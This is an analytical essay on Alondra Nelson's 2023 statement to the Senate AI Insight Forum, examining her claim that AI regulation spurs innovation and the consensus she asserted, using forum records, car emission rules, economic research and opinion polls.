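# Alondra Nelson's October 2023 statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum on innovation

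## The Senate forum and Nelson's part in it

On October 24, 2023, the sociologist Alondra Nelson gave the United States Senate a four-page written statement on artificial intelligence and innovation. She had been a senior science official in the Biden White House until that February. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) argued that Congress was slowing AI down by failing to make rules for it: "The lack of regulation is actually handcuffing innovation." She said that without clear law, small businesses hesitate, companies are confused, researchers don't know where to focus and the public doesn't know what it can demand. She also argued that Congress, industry and civil society already shared most of the principles a law would need.

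Nelson wrote the statement for the second of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings in autumn 2023 where senators heard from invited experts on AI.

### How the forums worked

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, announced the forums on June 21, 2023, in a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued mainly that ordinary hearings were too slow. In those hearings, witnesses read opening statements and senators then take five minutes each to ask questions on different issues. Congress had little experience legislating on AI, and Schumer thought the technology would have turned into something new by the time Congress acted through hearings alone. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers to argue with each other at one table while senators listened.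 Committees would still hold hearings and draft the bills. Three senators hosted the forums with him: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running log for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists meetings from September 13 to December 6 on subjects including jobs, elections and "doomsday scenarios". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other heads of large technology companies attended the first. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) describes the format of that meeting. Each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. More than 60 senators came but could not question the guests directly, and the hosts did not admit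 the press or the public.

That format annoyed members of both parties. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but complained to reporters that senators were sitting there without asking questions, Axios (2023) reported. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the broader public. The hosts could meet West's objection by inviting other people, but the secrecy was part of the forum's design. Schumer told reporters that later forums might be open, then kept the next one closed too.

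### The second forum

The October meeting, in the Russell Senate Office Building, lasted three hours, half the time of its predecessor, and had 21 guests. Miller lists them all:

| Background | Guests |
|---|---|
| Investors | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Steve Case (Revolution), John Doerr (Kleiner Perkins) |
| Company executives | Manish Bhatia (Micron), Patrick Collison (Stripe), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Sean McClain (AbSci), Evan Smith (Altana Technologies) |
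| Academics | Tyler Cowen (George Mason), Jodi Forlizzi (Carnegie Mellon), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Kofi Nyarko (Morgan State), Rafael Reif (formerly president of MIT), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown) |
| Labor and civil rights | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute), Derrick Johnson (NAACP), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology) |
| Other AI and policy organizations | Ylli Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Stella Biderman (EleutherAI), Austin Carson (SeedAI), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |

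Investors and company executives held eight of the 21 seats. This was a considerable shift from the September meeting, where, by Miller's estimate, public figures from well-known technology companies made up around 60 percent of the guests. The filmmaker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 people Schumer had called so far, the president of the Writers Guild of America, was an artist. The press paid far less attention than in September, as Axios noted in *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023).

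The forum was held behind closed doors, so outsiders know the discussion only from what senators and guests chose to report. The written statements are a more reliable record. Schumer's office published statements from 18 guests, including Nelson, on its page *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The list omits Cowen, Tegmark and Venkatasubramanian.

Guests who spoke to Miller afterwards called the meeting civil and optimistic, but described a split over how much regulation was reasonable. Andreessen had published a manifesto hostile to AI regulation the week before, and Reeve Givens found the tension "very visible in the room", though not insurmountable. Venkatasubramanian heard many of the business guests ask for "rules of the road" and thought the rest was "a question of degree". In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers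 increased R&D funding* (2023), Rounds said some of the differences were over how to handle large language models (the systems behind chatbots), privacy, and who controls the databases developers use to train them. One person in the room told Axios that there was skepticism about licensing AI developers. When Tegmark, who had helped write an open letter that March calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, raised the risks of AI that outstrips human abilities, another guest told him that they should not talk about it. These disagreements are relevant to Nelson's statement, which relies heavily on the idea that people agree.

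### Two kinds of innovation

Schumer organized the day around two kinds of innovation. "Transformational" innovation brings new benefits, such as cures, better education, a safer food supply and stronger national security. "Sustainable" innovation reduces harms such as job loss, racial and gender bias and economic displacement, as well as the chance that the technology becomes unmanageable. The second term is odd, since most people would call much of what it covers regulation. Schumer equated sustainable innovation with guardrails in the floor speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*. Nelson also uses the word "guardrails" for rules that limit how people may build or use AI.

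The day after the forum, Schumer said that private firms do well at transformational innovation but need some financial help from government and a fair environment for smaller companies. He said guardrails have to come from government because not every company can be expected to restrain itself, let alone in concert with the others. A firm that holds back while its rivals press on puts itself at a disadvantage. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, published by Senate Democrats, he described the hard part as a balance between "placing guardrails and preserving innovation".

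Nelson did not accept the division. "We need all the innovation to be transformational," she told Tech Policy Press after the meeting, because "the status quo is not sustainable." She wanted senators to ask which investments and incentives would steer AI toward public goods, such as addressing climate change and unequal health care. She also thought the word "transformational" needed much more detail before it could guide anyone.

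Some of this is a play on words, since by "sustainable" Schumer meant less harmful and was not defending the status quo. But Nelson also disagrees with the idea of a balance, which assumes that more guardrails mean less innovation. In the statement she calls the choice between innovation and social benefit a false one.

Schumer's view was closer to Nelson's than his wording in October suggests. In June he had warned that if people thought AI unsafe and saw no adequate guardrails, this would "stifle or even halt innovation altogether", which is nearly Nelson's thesis. He was concerned with public distrust. Nelson also cites low confidence, but she puts more weight on businesses and researchers holding back because nobody has told them the rules.

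### The show of hands and the $32 billion

In September Schumer had asked his guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. In October he asked whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding, and all hands rose again, Venkatasubramanian told Henshall (2023), who covered the forum for TIME. Schumer's prepared closing remarks, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, say that "almost all" of the experts called for sustained federal investment; by the next day he was speaking of "universal agreement". The vote is weak evidence of consensus because the question specified no amount or purpose, and many of those answering worked in fields that stood to receive the money.

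Senators came away from the forum with a figure of $32 billion a year. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission's 2021 final report urged the government to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. After the forum, Rounds repeated the last steps of that schedule: $8 billion in the coming year, then $16 billion, then $32 billion. Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was one of the 21 guests.

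Halfway through the meeting, Schumer told reporters that the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of computing power and data for academic researchers, needed funding "with at least $32 billion", but the commission had meant that figure for all non-defense AI research. He later described the figure correctly on the Senate floor, and added that almost everyone at the meeting regarded it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

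Actual spending never came near it. In *Innovation Lightbulb*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank where Schumer had launched the forums, puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had wanted by then.

Nelson's statement sets no spending target. In her requests to Congress, she mentions funding only for tools to assess the risks of AI systems and frameworks for auditing them. She came to ask for laws, while many participants and most of the press coverage focused on research budgets.

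### Nelson and the Blueprint

Nelson had spent her career studying how science and technology affect people's standing as citizens, and most of that work involves race. Her books include *Body and Soul* (2011), on the Black Panther Party's fight against medical discrimination, and *The Social Life of DNA* (2016). She taught at Yale, became the first dean of social science at Columbia and then led the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit. In 2019 she joined the faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, New Jersey, according to the institute's biography, *Alondra Nelson*.

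Nelson reached government through her research. In 2016 she began interviewing former Obama officials for a book on science policy, and in 2020 some of them brought her into the Biden campaign's science committee, as she told Ghaziani (2024) in *Lead with Your Heart*. After the election, the transition team offered her a post at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. When she was first approached, her reaction was that OSTP doesn't hire sociologists. The administration changed the traditional title of deputy director for science and made her the first deputy director for science and society.

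In February 2022 the head of the office, Eric Lander, resigned after Politico reported on a White House investigation into his conduct. President Biden then chose Nelson to "perform the duties of director" until the Senate confirmed a permanent successor (*President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership*, 2022). She ran the office for eight months. Her statement lists her permanent rank, principal deputy director, followed by "Performing the Duties of the Director". Most people shorten this to "acting director", including the Institute for Advanced Study in its biography of her, while FedScoop called her the former OSTP director. She left the White House on February 10, 2023, and returned to Princeton, as the Institute announced in *Alondra Nelson to Conclude Distinguished Term at White House*. She therefore spoke at the forum as a professor and as a fellow of the Center for American Progress,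 a policy institute, and no longer for the administration.

Her best-known work in office was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which began with a WIRED essay, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). Lander and Nelson wrote that the country had once adopted a bill of rights to guard against a powerful new government and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. They pointed to facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests and to a medical algorithm that understates the severity of kidney disease in Black patients. They suggested that the government could enforce such rights by refusing to buy software that violates them, holding its contractors to them, or adopting new laws.

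OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, after spending a year consulting hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives. In *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) presented it as five protections, including safety, privacy and freedom from discrimination, with a technical companion on putting them into practice. They invited policymakers to write the protections into law.

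The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binds no one unless lawmakers write its principles into law. In the disclaimer in the White House's *About this Document*, OSTP described it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right that a person could enforce in court, changes no existing statute and does not oblige companies or federal agencies to comply. OSTP also noted that the principles might not apply in full to law enforcement and national security. In her statement, Nelson mentions the Blueprint as a resource that members of Congress and organizations across the political spectrum have used. A year after publishing it, she was asking the Senate for legislation, which the White House could not enact.

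### The order of the statement

Nelson opens with the promise and danger of AI, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could replace 300 million full-time jobs and raise world output by seven percent. She lists harms she considers already present, such as wrongful imprisonment, denied mortgages and misinformation, and blames the lack of clear guidance from Congress for confusion among businesses, researchers and the public. She credits Congress, the administration and federal agencies with some useful tools, including the Blueprint, but criticizes those in industry who treat safety as something to give up for progress. She argues that regulation often spurs innovation, citing catalytic converters, wastewater treatment and quieter aircraft.

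Nelson then lists seven points on which she sees "burgeoning consensus" and calls for a framework that would clarify existing law and add new approaches. She offers ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious health research, as a model. Her requests come only on the third page, in five sentences that each begin with "Let's". She asks for data protection; accountability and transparency; consumer protections with a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm); a ban on algorithmic discrimination (when automated systems unjustifiably treat people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait); and a more even playing field, so that new companies can compete with the large ones. On the last page she appeals to American leadership and ends by telling "the people in this room" that the matter is up to them.

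## The argument that regulation helps innovation

Nelson's argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a lack of rules creates uncertainty, which holds back companies, researchers and the public. The second is that rules steer inventors toward work that benefits the public. Either could be true without the other. Congress could write clear rules that did the public no good, or it could force an industry to produce useful inventions while leaving companies unsure for years what the law would require. American carmakers faced roughly the latter situation in the 1970s, and theirs is the first example Nelson gives.

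### Whether missing rules hold companies back

Nelson gives no study or case for the uncertainty claim. The best support at the forum came from the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whose statement, *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), drew on conversations with executives, engineering heads, compliance staff and data scientists at many companies. Their two reasons to "wait and see" were that their rivals faced no common rules and that nobody knew what rules Washington would write. A company that spends money on testing its systems for bias is at a disadvantage, at least for a while, against a competitor that doesn't, and a law that bound both would remove that disadvantage.

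Venkatasubramanian had worked on the Blueprint at the White House, so his support for Nelson's view is not independent. His account is also narrower than her claim that the lack of regulation is "handcuffing innovation". The companies he describes were putting off safeguards, but he complains in the same remarks that they were spending billions of dollars on AI, without a clear strategy, because they felt they had to keep up.

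Investment figures in a report that Nelson cites support the same conclusion. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (Goldman Sachs, March 2023), puts private investment in AI in 2021 at $53 billion in the United States and $94 billion worldwide. Both figures had grown more than fivefold in real terms in five years. Investment might have grown even faster under clear rules, but investors as a group do not seem to have been held back by the lack of them.

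The history of car exhaust rules offers better evidence for the uncertainty claim. In 1998 the Clinton administration, carmakers and northeastern states agreed to put cleaner cars on the road before federal law could require them, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) explains that the companies accepted a stricter standard than they had to because EPA offered them stable rules and brought the federal and Californian standards closer together. So firms will sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for predictability. But these firms wanted relief from rules that differed and kept changing, a problem that regulation creates as well as solves.

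### The figures on jobs and growth

Nelson took her opening numbers from the same Goldman Sachs report but described one of them differently. She wrote that 300 million full-time jobs "could be replaced", while Hatzius and colleagues wrote that AI could "expose the equivalent of" that many to automation.

The economists started with data on the tasks that make up more than 900 American occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types of work activity, up to a moderate level of difficulty, and calculated what share of each occupation's workload this represented. They then made similar estimates for Europe and extended them to the rest of the world, arriving at 18 percent of all work. The 300 million figure adds up these partial shares, so four people who could each have a quarter of their work done by AI count as one job, though all four may stay employed.

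Hatzius and colleagues also roughly estimated what share of US jobs AI would replace. They assumed that AI would probably replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job. On that assumption, it would substitute for 7 percent of current employment, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, the bank's public summary, keeps the word "expose" and warns that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs.

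Nelson stays closer to the source on growth than on jobs. The economists thought that AI could "eventually" raise annual world output by 7 percent if it delivered on its promise. She leaves out "eventually" but keeps "could", and she adds in her next sentence that AI might complement or create jobs. Her slip on jobs does little harm to her argument because she uses the numbers only to show how much is at stake, and they are not evidence for or against regulation.

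### What counts as "true innovation"

Nelson claims that regulation often spurs "true innovation", by which she means innovation that uses science and technology "for the betterment of society". Her definition makes this claim easier to defend. If only socially useful inventions count, a rule that moves effort toward social goals increases true innovation almost automatically, and the inventions it prevents count as losses only if they too would have made society better.

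Testing the claim requires separating the amount of innovation from its direction. If a carmaker moves a hundred engineers from engine power to exhaust control, the direction of its research changes but the amount doesn't. If it hires a hundred extra engineers for the exhaust work, the amount of research increases too. People who complain that regulation slows innovation are usually talking about the amount, so an example of better direction doesn't address their complaint.

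Venkatasubramanian gives three examples. Researchers trying to detect discrimination in automated decisions produced tools that developers now use to check whether a system works consistently for different groups, and IBM distributes one of his own methods. Other researchers wanted AI systems to explain their decisions so that people could appeal mistakes, and scientists have since used the same techniques to look for patterns in cosmology and chemistry. Privacy research has made it possible to analyze US census data while protecting the people in it.

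If he is right, research that began with people's rights also had benefits elsewhere, so total innovation may have grown. But he credits academics, community advocates and journalists with this work, and says that very few companies took part. The researchers did it out of concern about harm, without an AI law requiring it. His examples therefore support a law that gets companies to adopt safeguards more strongly than one that gets people to invent them.

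### The catalytic converter

Nelson writes only that the Clean Air Act encouraged companies to expand the "manufacture and use" of catalytic converters, which clean exhaust chemically before it leaves the car. She is right not to credit the law with the invention. Ann Carlson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, recounts in Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) that Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s. (An EPA page on the results of clean air policy wrongly lists catalysts among technologies "not known in 1970".) Houdry's device could not work with leaded gasoline, and nobody had tested it in severe cold or heat.

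Carmakers showed little interest in emission controls. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep the devices off the market, in an antitrust case that ended in a settlement. Local officials could not do much. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require control devices on cars sold there, but the county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market, and manufacturers had little reason to perfect one while nobody had to buy it.

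In 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. The law let companies choose the technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) treats it as a leading case of technology-forcing regulation, in which government sets a deadline for a standard that companies can meet only with technology not yet in wide commercial use. Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor in the Senate, said it might ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Ford told Congress that, with the technology it had, it could not keep producing cars after January 1, 1975.

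The companies then developed the technology while fighting the deadline. The law allowed EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, and five manufacturers applied. The agency had trouble judging whether they were telling the truth. Vinsel points out in *Establishing the State of the Art* that since 1969 a court-approved settlement had forbidden the industry to share its research on emission controls, which left regulators short of information too. A federal appeals court ordered EPA to grant the extra year. California, which may set stricter standards than the rest of the country with EPA's permission, did not wait. In 1973 EPA let it impose rules for 1975 cars that carmakers could meet only with catalytic converters. EPA also ordered gas stations to offer unleaded gasoline, which the converters needed to work, from the start of 1975.

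The National Research Council's figures show how quickly the technology spread among new cars:

| Model year | No catalyst | Oxidizing catalyst | Three-way catalyst and/or fuel injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | none | none |
| 1975 | 16.7% | 80.7% | 2.4% |
| 1980 | none | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | none | 31.0% | 69.0% |

Oxidizing catalysts remove hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Three-way catalysts also remove nitrogen oxides, but they need electronic controls to keep the air-fuel mixture within a narrow range. Congress meanwhile postponed the full standards to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the nitrogen oxide standard to 1.0 gram per mile. Cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original deadline.

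New passenger vehicles are now roughly 99 percent cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. Other policies could have contributed, including cleaner gasoline, fuel economy standards and smog checks. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* compared these explanations and concluded that exhaust standards caused most of the fall in emission rates. Buyers paid for some of this. Lee and colleagues cite an EPA estimate that the 90 percent cut added about $746 to the cost of each vehicle.

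This example is strong evidence that a rule can change the direction of an industry's work, but poor evidence that regulation reduces uncertainty, since the companies spent most of a decade not knowing which standard would apply or when. It also depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. The companies had a working principle to build on, and the Kleinman Center researchers note that no comparable device exists for carbon dioxide. Congress could also state its goal in grams per mile and have every manufacturer run the same test. Venkatasubramanian says researchers have many ways to measure unequal outcomes from automated decisions, but legislators would still have to choose among them.

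### Wastewater, aircraft noise and ARPA-H

Nelson gives her other two precedents a sentence each. She writes that the Clean Water Act "pushed industry to innovate" in wastewater treatment and that federal aviation rules "got us planes" that make much less noise. Judging whether these rules forced new technology requires knowing what treatment plants and aircraft engines could already do when the rules took effect, but Nelson gives neither the standards nor the dates. A rule can also be useful when it follows technology, by making every company adopt what the best ones already have. According to the National Research Council, European regulators required new car exhaust controls only after the controls had succeeded in the American market. Such rules spread inventions without prompting them, so the wastewater and aircraft examples, as Nelson presents them, add little to the direction claim.

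ARPA-H is a stranger example. Nelson says the health research agency shows how effective government can be when it "has put down guardrails in a domain", but she describes a partnership with universities and industry to advance technology and equity, and names no limit that the agency's law places on anyone. An agency that pays for research is an example of public spending, which nearly everyone at the forum already supported. Its success would be weak evidence about the effects of rules that restrict companies.

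Nelson could have cited research that compares the two approaches directly. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), a study of the equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from power plant exhaust, found that regulation did more to bring about inventions than public research spending did, and that companies began inventing when they merely expected regulation. The second finding complicates the uncertainty claim, because the companies Venkatasubramanian described waited when they expected rules. One possible reason for the difference is that the makers of sulfur controls could tell what the rules would demand.

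### Tests of the Porter hypothesis

Economists have argued about the general question since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. Most economists had assumed that such rules made companies less competitive. Porter argued that companies overlook waste, and that a strict rule makes them search for improvements that can repay the cost of obeying it. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues give the standard objection that if profitable ways to reduce pollution existed, profit-maximizing companies would already be using them. They reviewed two decades of research and found the evidence conflicting.

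People use the name "Porter hypothesis" for claims of different strength. Lanoie and Ambec's *Environmental policy, innovation and performance* distinguishes a weak version, in which regulation stimulates certain kinds of environmental innovation, from a strong one, in which the savings more than pay for compliance. A "narrow" version holds that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. Nelson's claim about the direction of innovation requires only the weak version. When she calls the choice between innovation and social benefit a false one, she relies on something closer to the strong version.

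Lee and colleagues tested the idea on the car industry. They compared the timing of 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls from 1970 to 1998 with the strictness of the rules, which they measured by the cost of the required equipment. They controlled for patenting in car technology generally. Patenting rose with the demanding standards of the early 1970s and again with those of the early 1990s. It fell after the mid-1970s, as Congress put off the deadlines, and stayed below fifty patents a year until the late 1980s. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded to the rules.

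The study supports the weak version well, but it has two gaps that matter for Nelson's argument. Patents don't show whether an invention paid for itself. Lee and colleagues also say they don't know whether companies took the money from other research, so total innovation could have stayed the same or fallen. The competitive advantage was also limited, because American firms became more inventive than foreign ones only in the first years of the rules. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), the published version of the study, calls the effect temporary.

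The results are mixed on whether strict rules favor large companies, which would matter to Nelson because she wants new firms to be able to compete. Carmakers with a bigger share of the market patented more, but the rules also created business for suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard, which did not sell cars. Strict standards can also discourage investment. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work warning that a firm may hesitate to invest in a new system if a competing design could win.

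### The argument from competition with China

Almost all of this research is about pollution, as Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, acknowledges in a footnote to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is the most direct recent defense of Nelson's position. It argues against the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win a race in AI, which by then had powerful supporters. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI warned the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

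Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that uncertain liability paralyzes companies, and that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to be worth the risk. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a reason to doubt that deregulation brings lasting security, but it doesn't show that rules speed up innovation. Someone who fears losing the race could also argue that when the gap is this small, even a short delay might mean losing the lead.

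Abiri's article makes a legal argument and does not measure how AI rules have affected AI companies. On pollution, he cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that regulation can encourage cleaner technology and generally has small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules worked the same way, both the warnings about a dying industry and Nelson's talk of handcuffs would be exaggerated.

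### Nelson's version of 2025

Nelson returned to the subject in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, a spring 2025 essay for the magazine *The Bridge*. She rejects the picture of technology as a hare and government as a tortoise that can never catch up, and argues that some companies create the gap themselves. She gives the example of Uber, which entered markets where the rules for its kind of service were undefined. Companies like it insisted that taxi laws didn't apply to them because they were something new. She sees AI companies making the same argument.

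Nelson's 2023 statement to the Senate described an industry that was confused by the absence of rules and would welcome guidance, but the essay describes some companies that seek out that absence and profit from it. Both kinds of company may exist, but a firm that chooses a market because it has no rules isn't suffering from uncertainty. The essay gives a better reason than the statement does for regulating such firms, which is that they cause harm while avoiding laws that bind everyone else.

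Nelson recommends that policymakers apply existing law first, since that is the fastest response available. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did this in 2022 when it explained how disability law covers hiring software, and the Federal Trade Commission did it in 2024 when it pursued companies that used AI to deceive people. Nelson also recommends writing new law where existing law falls short. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, the plaintiffs have to argue that a company selling hiring software counts as an "employer". Finally, she recommends that policymakers revise often, as software developers do. Her model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which has a version number so that the agency can update it.

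The advice to revise rules often suits a technology that changes quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. A company planning several years ahead gains less from a rule that may soon change, and carmakers patented less once Congress began moving its deadlines. The framework Nelson presents as a model avoids this problem because it is voluntary. Congress would have to address it in a binding law, perhaps by keeping the goal fixed and revising only the methods of testing for it.

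## The seven principles Nelson said were widely agreed

Nelson thought Congress could act at once because people already agreed on what AI rules should achieve. She listed seven points of "burgeoning consensus" that she saw on Capitol Hill, in civil society and in industry. Five restate the Blueprint's principles, and two are new. The table compares her points with OSTP's one-sentence summaries of the Blueprint's principles.

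| Nelson's point (2023) | Blueprint principle (2022) | Missing from Nelson's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems should be safe and effective for everyone | Safe and effective systems | Nothing of substance |
| We need data privacy protections | Data privacy | People's say over how others use their data |
| People should know, at a minimum, when AI is in use | Notice and explanation | How and why the system affected the outcome |
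| People should be free to opt out | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | The words "where appropriate", and access to a person who can fix problems |
| AI should not discriminate in any form | Algorithmic discrimination protections | Equitable design and use |
| AI should work for national security, not against it | None | New point |
| The United States should set international AI standards | None | New point |

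### Explanation and human review

OSTP's summaries were not much longer than this list, but they kept the explanation and the human reviewer. The full Blueprint calls for explanations that are technically valid and useful to the person affected, even when the automated system was only one input to a decision. With notice alone, a rejected job applicant learns that software screened the application but not what counted against it, which makes the rejection hard to appeal. Nelson's "at a minimum" suggests she knew she was asking for less. She later asks Congress for transparency, which could include explanations, but she doesn't list explanations among the widely agreed principles.

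Nelson's opt-out principle is stronger than the Blueprint's in that it drops the condition "where appropriate", so as worded it covers every AI system. It is weaker in that it leaves out the right to reach a person who can reconsider a decision, which someone who can't avoid a system may need more than the right to opt out. The Blueprint applied only to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and Nelson's list has no such limit.

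Other guests included principles that Nelson left out. Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, listed notice with explanation, and human alternatives "where appropriate", among the points on which she saw "helpful convergence". Venkatasubramanian also called for explainable AI systems. Givens's claim was more modest than Nelson's, because the convergence she described was between two government documents, the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework. Their similarity is little evidence of what companies or senators would accept.

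As evidence of the consensus, Nelson cites OSTP's year of consultation, which she says found similar agreement. That process can show which concerns come up often, but not how many people hold them. It provides no evidence for the two new points. The Blueprint left defense and intelligence to separate policies, and OSTP stated that the Blueprint did not determine the American position in any international negotiation. The new points are also goals for a country, unlike the other five, which protect individuals.

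### What the public agrees on

Polls from 2025 and 2026 can test whether agreement of this kind exists, though they can't show what Americans thought when Nelson wrote. They do show agreement on safety and data. In a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose president sat at the same forum as Nelson, 80 percent of adults wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Support was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The question is useful because it includes a trade-off, but it also combines two of Nelson's principles, so some of those who said yes might not accept slower development for privacy alone.

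The same survey found that only 2 percent fully trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. That gives people a reason to want protection from discrimination, though they can distrust a technology without supporting a ban.

The public also wants human contact, which Nelson's list leaves out. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, more than 73 percent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026). Support crossed party lines and extended to the people most positive about AI.

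Whether people want to avoid AI altogether depends on the decision. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 14 percent would have opted out of AI by choosing a human alone, while 81 percent wanted both and 3 percent wanted only AI. More people rejected AI in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 percent said AI should play no part in those decisions, and fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision unsupervised.

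Nelson's point about American leadership seems to matter less to the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is only a rough guide, because setting international standards is a different goal from competing with China.

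### Companies, investors and senators

The business guests accepted many of the problems on Nelson's list but, unlike her, did not say what each person should be entitled to. Cohere, which builds language models for other companies, came closest to her position. Its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) named bias, privacy and security as significant risks and said that developers need to know when to keep humans involved. In *Written Statement by John Doerr* (2023), the investor included bias and privacy among "huge challenges" and supported "prudent safeguards", but he asked for computing power, research money, green cards for computer science graduates and an end to antitrust proposals that made startups harder to sell. *Written Statement by Steve Case* (2023) told senators it was their job to limit what could go wrong, but also warned them not to let worry about AI "hamstring" American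 leadership.

None of the three mentions a right to know when AI is in use or a right to opt out. Doerr and Case emphasize staying ahead of China most, which the public ranks fairly low. Nelson's seven points have support, but different groups support different ones.

Privacy is the clearest case of disagreement. Senator Rounds told FedScoop that there was significant consensus about AI's problems and their solutions, but he named privacy and control of data among the exceptions. Nelson's phrase "data privacy protections" can hide that dispute, because a company could offer strong security and still train on data that nobody had agreed to give it. Cohere wrote about protecting sensitive data, which a company can do by keeping its customers' records secure. Surya Mattu, who runs a lab at Princeton that investigates technology companies, told Miller after the fourth forum that people needed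 clear disclosures about consent, partly because companies were collecting data to train their models.

Castro, a later guest, rejected the premise. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he warned policymakers against rushing to regulate AI over privacy concerns, because he expected many of the fears to fade as earlier ones had.

Even the principle of notice, the most modest of the seven, drew objections. At the seventh forum, on copyright and transparency, the Motion Picture Association opposed any requirement that studios put "MADE WITH AI" labels in film scenes, saying it could violate the constitutional ban on compelled speech. Nelson's wording is broad enough to cover film scenes, which the Blueprint did not clearly cover because nobody's job or benefits depend on them.

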